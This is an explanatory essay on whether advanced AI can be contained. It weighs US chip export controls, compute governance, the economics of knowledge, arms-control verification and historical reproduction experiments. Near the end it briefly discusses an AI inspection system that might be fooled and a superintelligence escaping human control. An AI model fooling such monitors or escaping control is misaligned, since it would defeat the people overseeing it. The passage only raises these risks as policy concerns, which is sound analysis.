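# Can the spread of AI be contained? Scientific know-how, controllable products and the evidence on each

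## What it means to say that AI can or cannot be contained

In technology policy, containment means keeping a capability from a given actor, either permanently or for a time. Its opposite, diffusion, can mean the spread of a technology's use or of the ability to build it, and one often happens without the other. A country may use AI in every office and still be unable to build it. AI safety researchers also use "containment" to mean confining an AI system so that it cannot act on the outside world, which is a separate subject. The capability in dispute here is that of advanced AI models, large neural networks that companies train on vast amounts of data with thousands of specialised chips. American and Chinese firms build the strongest of them. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it also briefly restricted foreign access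 to a finished American model. Well-informed analysts disagree about whether any of this can succeed. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because they mean different things by success.

### The two positions

The case against containment starts from the claim that AI is know-how. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that software and know-how, unlike large amounts of fissile material, are almost impossible to secure, and that denying chips to Chinese firms has sped up their search for substitutes. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium, because people can copy technical knowledge without limit and because the few companies that dominate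 chipmaking will not always do so. Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China that he publicly backed the chip controls in January 2023, when it seemed plausible that they would give the United States a big lead. He now argues that they have failed, because Chinese companies have still built very good models.

Chris McGuire, who helped design the chip controls in the Biden White House, defended them in a 2026 podcast debate with Mallaby, the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He said that computing power is the bottleneck in AI, that America and its allies control the machines that make advanced chips, and that a chip shortage hurts more each year as the best models need more chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that algorithms and data are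 intangible, but chips are physical objects that governments can track and keep from smugglers. They want states to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium.

McGuire admits that the controls have loopholes that smugglers use, and Graylin accepts that restrictions on chipmaking tools have held Chinese manufacturers back in the near term. The dispute bears on a choice that, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the American government faced by December 2026, between bargaining with China over technology and robustly enforcing the controls on chips and compute.

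### Know-how and goods

A working distinction helps to sort these claims. Call a technology science-based if its advance rests mainly on general knowledge that others can learn or rediscover. Call it product-based if its use depends on physical goods or equipment that few can make and that their makers can withhold. A published method for encrypting messages comes close to the pure science-based case. The lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, on which the leading Taiwanese chipmaker depends and which a single Dutch company supplies, come close to the product-based one. (Keith Pavitt's well-known classification of 1984 also has a "science-based" class, but Pavitt was sorting firms by where their innovations come from, which is a different matter.)

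AI does not fall neatly under either heading, because a working model needs five ingredients of different kinds:

- Algorithms, the methods for building and training a model, are knowledge.
- Data are information, which anyone with a copy can copy again, though the owner of a collection may keep it secret.
- Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, comes from chips, and chips are goods.
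- Skilled people carry knowledge, including tacit knowledge: skill gained by practice that written instructions do not convey.
- Finished weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are information that companies sell the use of like a product, and whoever holds them can run the model.

The difficulty of withholding an ingredient also depends on how its owners behave. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* points out that American companies give away much of their general-purpose AI software for commercial reasons. The specialised data that make such software useful have been harder to get. Access to weights varies most, since a company may keep them on its own servers and sell the model's answers, or publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Mallaby notes that users can strip the safeguards from a published model and that nobody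 can switch it off when someone uses it for an attack.

Access to one ingredient can also give a follower another. Mallaby describes how AI companies paid physicists with doctorates to write problems and solutions for their models to learn from. A follower can avoid that expense through distillation, which means putting questions to the finished model and training another model on its replies. Access to the product thus provides training data, even when the weights are kept secret. McGuire agrees that distillation lets Chinese firms follow faster, but says it replaces only part of training and none of the chips needed to run a model for its users.

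It is harder to say how far better algorithms can make up for missing chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 interview, Graylin said that ten times the compute might halve a model's error rate, while changing one line of code could bring a five- or tenfold gain. His figures are only an illustration offered in conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that compute matters, but it does not separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, says that clever engineering gets a follower reasonable performance,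 but that a developer at the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) needs both clever engineering and compute.

### How an export control works

The main legal tool for containing AI is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence before a listed item, software or technical information goes to a foreign recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. The seller names the item, the buyer and the intended use, and the bureau approves or refuses. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) lists what advocates of tight control would put under such rules: AI chips, large computing clusters, the weights of frontier models, and the work of Americans who help develop these in certain countries. Licensing could therefore cover three of the five ingredients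 in some form. It mostly could not cover algorithms, because American rules exempt published information.

"Export" has a wider meaning in law than in ordinary speech. If an American company gives a foreign national inside the United States access to a controlled technology, the law treats this as a "deemed export". The bureau can also tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, in what officials call an "is-informed" letter. It used both the deemed-export rule and such a letter on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time and so withdrew the models for everybody; the government later reversed the ban. The paper calls this the first American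 export control on an AI model rather than on chips, but according to McGuire in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Biden administration had already regulated the export of models, under rules its successor chose not to enforce.

Graylin and Rosenwasser add that such an order shuts most of the leading labs' engineers out of their own flagship models, because the foreign-born share of technical staff runs as high as 70%. Some foreign-born staff will be naturalised citizens, so the share locked out must be smaller, but the example still shows how quickly a rule about a finished product becomes a rule about people.

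American export controls can apply to goods that never enter the United States. Cremean (2026) traces this reach to two features of the Export Control Reform Act: catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items when the buyer or the use raises concern, and the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, the United States claims authority over an item made abroad if its maker relied on certain American technology. McGuire explains how this came to matter for AI. In 2020, the first Trump administration wanted to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, from the Taiwanese factories of TSMC. Neither company is American, but TSMC needed American tools to make advanced chips, which gave Washington a legal basis to act. In 2022, the Biden administration applied the same logic to certain chips for a whole country, rather than all chips for one company.

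The hook works only while American technology stays in the supply chain. McGuire thinks nobody can make advanced chips without it, because five firms, three of them American, make the vast majority of the equipment. Horowitz and Kahn reply that controls create the incentive to find substitutes. Allies are another constraint. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) describes how the Biden administration floated applying the rule to foreign products with only minimal American content, when Japan was already reluctant to match the full American controls, partly because it feared China's hold on critical minerals.

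Controls on shipping chips also leave a gap, because they do not by themselves stop anyone from renting them. McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations debate that a Chinese company could legally train its next model entirely on an American cloud service. Mallaby thought this was a bigger problem than enforcement. McGuire partly agreed, but pointed out that an American provider could in principle cut off a customer using its data centre, whereas nobody can cut off access to chips already in China.

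### For good or for a time

Very few people in this dispute defend denial, meaning keeping advanced AI from China for good. McGuire says he wants as large a lead as possible. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give the controlling country a window before competitors catch up. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Even Graylin allows that some controls might buy time in the unlikely event of direct conflict. A sceptic who shows that China has good models therefore refutes the case for denial, which McGuire was not making. The same evidence counts against delay only if China would have been no further along with all the chips it wanted.

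Mallaby, Graylin and McGuire disagree mainly about how much it matters to delay China. Mallaby recalls the head of a major AI company telling him, two or three years earlier, that it did not matter if the controls leaked, because slowing China by three or four years would be enough to finish the race. That argument works only if the race has a finish line, which is usually taken to be recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems improve their own successors so quickly that no follower can catch up. Graylin denies that any such line exists. Mallaby doubts it too, since a law firm, for example, must still get its clients' consent and secure their data before it can benefit from a brilliant model. McGuire says that his case never depended on a finish line and that a bigger lead is better than a smaller one.

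Without a finish line, the lag (the time a follower takes to match a leader's level of capability) has to be weighed against the time it takes to put a model to use. Mallaby estimates the Chinese lag at three to six months and thinks that faster application can outweigh it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also stresses who brings models to market sooner. McGuire accepts the comparison but says that no skill in application could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. These positions are compatible, and the disagreement is over whether export controls can ever lengthen the lag that much.

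### From whom

A measure may work against a rival great power but be useless against a small group of terrorists, or the reverse. China has its own chip factories, engineers and intelligence services. McGuire mentions private guesses that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $500 million on the model that made it famous in early 2025, and says a state-backed effort could raise that much. A terrorist group could not, but it doesn't need to train a frontier model if it can download one.

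The target of controls has also shifted over time. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, AI safety researchers first popularised the idea of compute as a chokepoint, as a way to prevent misuse in general, and the focus later moved to China. Hendrycks and colleagues have kept to something like the older aim. Their restrictions on chips and weights are aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They rely on deterrence against superpowers, with each side able to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and they call it implausible to secure AI secrets against the most capable states. Citing them as believers in containing China is therefore a mistake. Some advocates of control, by contrast, go further than McGuire. The strict version that Winter-Levy describes would withhold the best technology even from friendly or neutral countries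 such as India and the United Arab Emirates.

Mallaby argues that by making China the adversary, Washington gave up the chance to recruit it into a joint effort to keep dangerous AI from everyone else. McGuire answers that Beijing would not have cooperated in good faith, and that slowing China serves both purposes because the best open-weight models are Chinese. He said the same of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* in July 2026. His argument is fair for now, but it depends on who publishes the best weights, which McGuire concedes could change.

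Graylin considers hackers and terrorists a greater danger than the American or Chinese government. As part of his remedy, he wants the United States and China, which together supply the machines that synthesise biological molecules, to make those machines block dangerous orders. Someone who, like Graylin, believes that AI itself will spread can still support withholding the equipment that a misuser needs next.

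### The frontier or a fixed level

James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that developing the most advanced AI takes increasing amounts of computing power, while the amount needed to reach any given level of capability is falling. The second trend is known as a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

A hypothetical example shows how this can make both camps right at once. Suppose that today's best model takes 1,000 chips to train, that better methods halve the number needed to match it every year, and that the leaders quadruple the number they use every year. A follower stuck with 250 chips can match today's best model in two years. But by then the leaders are training on 16,000 chips, and the follower's stock has gone from a quarter of the size of theirs to one sixty-fourth.

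Relative position may be what counts in military and economic rivalry, and this is where McGuire is most confident. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may lack the chips for a frontier training run of reasonable length, if nobody sells it many more. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the frontier matters so much even between states, because a slightly older open model may be good enough for most business uses and for core military functions such as logistics and intelligence.

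The risk of a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid depends on how capable a model is in absolute terms. A model that can help someone carry out such an attack remains dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere, although the better model may help the defenders. Withholding chips is least effective against these threats, because the number needed keeps falling. McGuire acknowledges that he can imagine a small open model on a personal computer doing everything people now worry about, and he says he has no good answer to it. Hendrycks and colleagues would also protect the weights and build safeguards into the models, but neither measure stops a group from training an equivalent model itself once the methods are common knowledge and few chips are required.

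## Theory: why knowledge spreads and what can slow it

### Knowledge as an economic good

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that private companies do less basic research than is best for society because a company that makes a discovery pays the whole cost but collects only part of the benefit. Others can use the result too, without reducing the discoverer's ability to use it. Economists call such a good nonrival. A method for training AI models is nonrival because any number of companies can use it at once, whereas an AI chip is rival because a company training a model on it prevents others from using it until the training ends.

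A nonrival good may still be excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that information is only partly excludable. Anyone who uses information productively reveals some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs, regardless of legal protection. Arrow also noticed that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

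Paul Romer's 1990 theory of economic growth combined the two properties, treating technology as nonrival and partially excludable. The holder of a patent can stop a competitor from making the patented product, but not from studying the design and inventing a better one. Similarly, an AI company can keep its weights secret, but it cannot sell a model and also hide what the model does. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a breakthrough in autumn 2024, when it emerged that models do much better on many hard problems if they use more computation to reason before they reply. Competitors who learned only that much knew which line of research to pursue.

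Nelson and Arrow worried that companies would do too little research if they could not keep the benefits. A government that wants to contain a technology worries about the spread of knowledge itself. By the same economic reasoning, however, secrecy has a drawback: if others could use a discovery without making its owner worse off, keeping it from them forgoes whatever good they would have done with it.

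### Secrecy, skill and the capacity to learn

Even knowledge that eventually leaks may leak slowly, and AI companies have come to rely on this delay. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Advances in training now spread mainly through employees who switch companies, but also through leaks and parallel invention. Such secrets are hard to guard because a departing engineer can remember them; they are often small pieces of knowledge, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

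Other knowledge spreads slowly even when nobody hides it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described such tacit knowledge with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". He had watched a factory in Hungary import a machine for blowing light bulbs, identical to one that worked well in Germany, and fail for a whole year to make a single flawless bulb with it. The Hungarians had the machine but lacked the Germans' practice in running it. Large training runs seem to require a lot of this kind of practice. Pilz and colleagues describe them as a sophisticated engineering challenge, in which adding chips makes it harder to keep them all busy. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Someone who has seen many such failures can presumably judge better which ideas to trust, but that judgment is hard to convey in a paper.

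The spread of knowledge also depends on the recipient. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a company's ability to recognise, absorb and apply useful outside knowledge depends on what it already knows, which it learns largely by doing its own research. They called this ability absorptive capacity. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to recognise useful new knowledge in it.

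These obstacles slow some groups much more than others. A published method may save an established laboratory months but be useless to a group with no trained staff. The need for tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity therefore holds back terrorists and small states more than it does China, whose companies already train good models of their own. Chip controls might slow learning indirectly, because researchers with less compute run fewer experiments. Graylin instead expects scarcity to push Chinese engineers towards better methods. Both effects are plausible, and the theory doesn't establish which is larger.

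### How governable compute is

If know-how is so hard to hold, advocates of control have good reason to look for an ingredient that is not know-how. The fullest statement of the case for compute comes from nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few firms make the chips. They compare it on these four properties with the other things that go into a model and with the finished model itself:

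| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The grades are the researchers' own judgements, and each of the four "highs" for compute needs some qualification.

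Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. In 2024, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, then among Nvidia's best AI chips, drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Buildings that use this much power are hard to hide from satellites, although an owner might put one underground or inside a factory. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because most large data centres do ordinary computing for many customers, so observers still need the owner to report it. Sastry and colleagues add that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites.

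Chips are highly excludable because whoever holds one can cut off anyone else's access to it, but a government that wants to use that power has to control the holders. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as evidence that chips are not excludable enough to regulate the way states regulate uranium. Smuggling does show that control is imperfect. But because chips are rival, the number smuggled matters. A thousand smuggled chips give one buyer the use of only those thousand, whereas a training method has to be posted online only once for everybody to have it for good.

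Chips are also easy to count, and their makers publish how many operations they perform per second, but what these figures mean changes as chip designs change. Pilz and colleagues report that chips that calculate with less precise numbers, and are more specialised in other ways, have given AI developers up to ten times as much computing for their money. A legal threshold written for one number format can therefore fail to cover chips that use a newer one. Models trained with less compute are also not always less dangerous. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as the language model GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

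The industry is highly concentrated. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips in the most advanced size classes, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia has held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors, and TSMC relies on ASML for lithography machines. Unlike the other properties, this one isn't inherent to chips, which would still be solid, countable objects if fifty firms made them. Horowitz and Kahn insist that the concentration could end. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and mention a claim that manufacturers could make high-end chips without ASML's best machines, at a significant loss of efficiency. But those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so any change could still be a long way off.

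On balance, the case for controlling compute is good for large training runs but weakens as the amount of compute needed gets smaller. Sastry and colleagues accept this limit, since they recommend excluding small-scale computing from regulation.

### Why rivals seldom agree to limit such a technology

A government can restrict chips alone, but it may prefer an agreement with another state in which both hold back. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe asked why states reach such agreements over some weapons but not others. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they reasoned that dual use alone cannot explain why states fail to agree, and they looked at two more specific features.

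One feature is distinguishability, the ease of telling a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Where the difference is hard to see, each side needs closer inspection to catch the other cheating. The other feature is integration, how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors who visit an isolated facility learn little about anything else, but if a technology is used everywhere, inspectors who check one use may pick up military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, verification requires intrusive inspections that would reveal too much for states to allow them. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

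They tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies, dividing some by period to make 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone, including cyber weapons, recent drones and modern spacecraft. Only one of the five led to an agreement between states, the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no procedure for verifying compliance.

The cases that changed over time are the most persuasive, because the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the talks failed over inspections. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space missions as for its missiles, so only inspectors on the ground could have told the two apart. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed at well-known launch centres. American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections, and the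 two sides agreed on limits.

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to control by treaty. The 1967 treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of orbit needed no inspections, because the few satellites then in use had easily recognisable purposes. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Other things also changed in those years, including relations between the superpowers, but the talks of 1978–79 had stalled over how to distinguish repair craft from weapons before relations collapsed.

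Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall squarely in the dead zone. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and a state that opened the code to inspectors would risk exposing many other things that run on it. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they did not test their theory on technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. States might also agree to limit something easier to check than AI itself, such as the number of advanced chips in one place. Inspectors could then count the chips without judging what each was for. But such a limit would apply to hospitals and banks as well as armies, and states are reluctant to give up valuable civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what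 states do with AI rather than what they possess, although they admit that a violation would then come to light only after the damage was done.

Distinguishability also affects controls that one side imposes alone. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that it depends on a country's institutions as well as on the technology. From the 1990s, American officials approved exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly strengthen its armed forces. As the Chinese state directed private firms more closely and those firms worked more closely with the military, officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian from military uses, and moved towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot warns against generalising from a single case, but the account explains how officials who said they were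 targeting only the Chinese military came to write rules that affected Chinese business broadly.

### Falling costs help followers and leaders alike

Even if a limit on chips is perfectly enforced, progress in using them can weaken it. Pilz and colleagues model this progress, and two of the three, Heim and Pilz, also worked on the case for governing compute, which their model shows weakening. In the model, money buys computing operations at a rate that depends on hardware, and those operations produce performance at a rate that depends on algorithms. If *i* is the money spent on compute, performance is *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ is the first step and *f*ₐ is the second. Engineers keep improving both the hardware and the algorithms.

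Training a model to correctly classify 93% of the images in a standard collection cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Better hardware doubled computing power per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the operations needed for this task about every nine months.

Rising efficiency has two effects. More people can afford to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. When a new ability first comes within reach, only the biggest spenders can train a model that has it. A medium-sized company can do so later, and eventually an individual can, but by then the biggest spenders have trained better models.

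The performance effect alone keeps leaders ahead but does not necessarily widen their advantage. Their advantage widens because they have raised their spending faster than others (GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million) and keep some of their discoveries to themselves. A ceiling on useful performance narrows the advantage. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much of a lead by reading them slightly better. We can therefore infer little about the value of a lead in compute from its size until we know whether the task has such a ceiling.

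### How long a gap in compute lasts

The access effect allows a rough calculation of how much time a shortage of chips buys. Suppose that a leader trains a model with all the compute it can muster, and that a follower has 1/*r* as much. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed to match that model by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the requirement has fallen to 1/*g*ᵗ of what the leader used. The follower catches up with that model when *g*ᵗ equals *r*, which gives

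lag = ln *r* / ln *g*.

In the earlier example, the follower had a quarter of the leader's chips and requirements halved annually, so *r* = 4, *g* = 2 and the lag was two years. With a much wider gap of *r* = 25, the lag is about 2.9 years if requirements fall threefold a year and 1.8 years if they fall sixfold. If the follower also doubles its compute every year, the gap closes by a factor of 2*g* a year, and the lag in the sixfold case drops to 1.3 years.

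Because of the logarithm, tighter controls add less time than one might expect. Doubling the gap from 25 to 50 adds less than five months when *g* is 6 and the follower's compute stands still. Under the same assumptions, a lead of 18 to 24 months, which McGuire thought no skill in application could offset, would require a gap of roughly 15 to 36. If the follower doubles its compute every year, the same lead would require a gap of about 42 to 144.

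The gap can change over time. If the leader quadruples its compute every year while the follower doubles its own, *r* doubles annually. With *g* at 6, each year's new models then take the follower over three months longer to match than the previous year's did. McGuire's claim that a chip shortage hurts more each year is correct in this model as long as the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's.

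The most important assumption here is that the follower learns every improvement in method as soon as the leader does. If each improvement reaches the follower *d* years late, a follower with constant compute falls behind by a further *d* years. Six months of secrecy would therefore lengthen the lag from 1.8 years to 2.3. To achieve the same with chip controls alone, a government would have to widen the gap from 25-fold to about 61-fold. If the follower's compute doubles every year, six months of secrecy adds only a little over four months to the lag, because the follower's growing stock of chips partly makes up for the delay. Secrecy may thus be very valuable compared with chip controls if a company can maintain it, though Arrow would have doubted that it could.

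The formula's other assumptions could make its answer too high or too low. It treats *g* as the same for everyone, but some experiments suggest that some of the best methods help only in very large training runs. If so, a follower with few chips benefits less from them. The formula also assumes that the follower trains its model unaided, but distillation would shorten the lag, and stolen or published weights could remove it. A follower under export controls cannot simply buy the newest hardware, so it misses part of the gain that others get. In the image-classification figures, hardware and algorithms together cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, whereas algorithms alone cut the number of operations about 2.5-fold. None of these quantities is settled for frontier models. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI list the future cost of training and the amount of compute needed to reach key capabilities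 among the main unknowns.

### Restricting the research itself

If *g* is above 1, every follower eventually reaches a given level of AI capability. The lag becomes very long only when methods nearly stop improving. For example, it is almost 18 years when *r* is 25 and *g* is 1.2. Keeping AI below a fixed level permanently therefore requires slowing research as well as withholding chips.

Scher accepts this conclusion. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which regards artificial superintelligence as a threat to human survival. He and his colleagues have drafted an international agreement that would combine chip controls with research restrictions to halt progress towards it. Unlike the American export controls, the agreement is meant to bind the leaders too. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its present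 level. If the pace of improvement slowed by the same proportion, a *g* of 6 would fall to 1.2 or less. But he calls the guess speculative, and a tenth of the researchers might well find more than a tenth of the ideas.

He then lists 28 measures governments could use to check that others were complying. He would rely mainly on spies and whistleblowers to find secret projects, and governments could reward them with money and asylum for their families. He also suggests international search warrants and interviews with researchers. Companies known to work on AI would have to accept much closer supervision, perhaps including resident auditors, like those the American nuclear regulator has stationed at power plants since 1978, and software that screens all their code for forbidden research. Inspectors would review training runs on large declared clusters for methods unknown before the ban, so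 that a group that discovered something in secret could not use those clusters to exploit it.

Small experiments would be hard to restrict. Scher cites a study of two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations behind them required no more computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Developers do need larger, more visible clusters to confirm that an idea works at scale, and for now they also need researchers with rare skills, of whom he estimates there are tens of thousands. If AI systems came to do the research themselves, developers would no longer need those researchers, and a hidden data centre would be enough. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem of all.

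Vaynman and Volpe's argument applies especially strongly here, since an inspector who reads a company's research code sees exactly what the company most wants to hide. Scher proposes letting an AI system read the code and report only violations. But the inspectors would still have to make sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had fooled it, and he does not claim that anyone can do this yet. He also leaves open which research to ban. This gap matters because, as he says, it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to. A narrow ban would miss discoveries that turn out to be important, while a broad one would stop a lot of harmless work and, by Nelson's reasoning, lose its benefits.

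There are also political objections. Scher warns that governments could turn the same machinery to surveillance, political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. Sastry and colleagues think privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit what a state may do to control talent. They also worry that rules against sharing information would handicap people who obey the law while doing little to deter foreigners and criminals. Horowitz and Kahn object to the whole approach because they think the nuclear regime depended on a global consensus about a uniquely destructive weapon. They argue that imitating it takes time away from practical standards in fields such as medicine and aviation. Scher could reply that standards for the use of AI do nothing to prevent a superintelligence that escapes human control. Whether that reply justifies policing research depends on how likely one thinks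 such a system is, and the two sides disagree strongly about that.

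## Experiments: how much can be rebuilt from published knowledge

Policing research makes sense only if outsiders could do something dangerous with the results. Several experiments provide evidence of how much they could do. In each, capable people or, more recently, AI systems tried to reproduce a technology from public sources.

### A bomb design from the open literature

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American officials were worried about which "Nth country" might come next. Dobson and Pipkorn played that country's scientists. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left a year later. The National Security Archive (2025), a research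 group, has published the declassified records of this Nth Country Experiment, but government reviewers blacked out most of the technical content.

The physicists could use only unclassified literature and technical help, along with Livermore's computers. Their overseers dealt with them only in writing, because a facial expression could have revealed that they were on the right track. They chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it appealed to them more as a problem. Two critics of the experiment said a government might have cared more about quick results.

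Dobson and Selden completed a draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, but nobody built anything. They learned whether their weapon would have worked only after their final briefing at Livermore, when, as Dobson recalled decades later, the veteran weapons designer James Frank told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

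This is good evidence that secrecy about design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s, at least against able people. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not. A real Nth country would have known this too, but without Frank, its physicists would have had to trust their own calculations or set off a test.

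The experiment did not test materials or manufacture. The physicists spent three person-years on the know-how and assumed that their imaginary country had the workshops and could make the nuclear material. An appendix to their report lists the material as the major expense, with plants costing about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people.

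### A laser that had to work

A design on paper can succeed by convincing experts, but the physicists whom the sociologist Collins (1974) studied in *The TEA Set* needed a working device. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser it had kept secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at each, and later at the five North American laboratories the technique had come from.

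Nobody he spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits and phone calls or by hiring people from a laboratory that already had one. Even then their first attempts often failed, because the people with working lasers didn't fully understand why they worked. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried this found the machining impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly.

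Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more.

Collins did not rule out building the laser from published sources. A French laboratory and a British defence laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. His sample was also small, and most of the delays he described were fairly short. He later described a much longer delay in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000). Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

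The bomb and laser cases seem to conflict, but they had different tests of success. Dobson and Selden had to satisfy weapons designers, while the laser builders had to produce a beam. Frank agreed with much of what Collins would later argue. In his briefings on the bomb experiment, he recalled the post-war belief that the secret of the bomb could be carried across a border on a few sheets of paper, and said that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

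A programmer who downloads a training program gets something that already runs, including hundreds of small choices that a journal article would leave out. Laser builders could not get a working device this way. How far Collins's finding applies to AI therefore depends a good deal on what developers release.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek's reasoning method

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 was an unplanned test. The company published the weights and a paper describing its method, but not its training code or data. The method teaches a model to reason by trial and error. The model attempts problems in mathematics and programming, software checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

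Within days, Jiayi Pan and other researchers at Berkeley built a small working version, called TinyZero. Their model had 3 billion parameters, or weights, compared with R1's 671 billion. It learned to check and revise its own attempts at an arithmetic puzzle, using less than $30 of computing.

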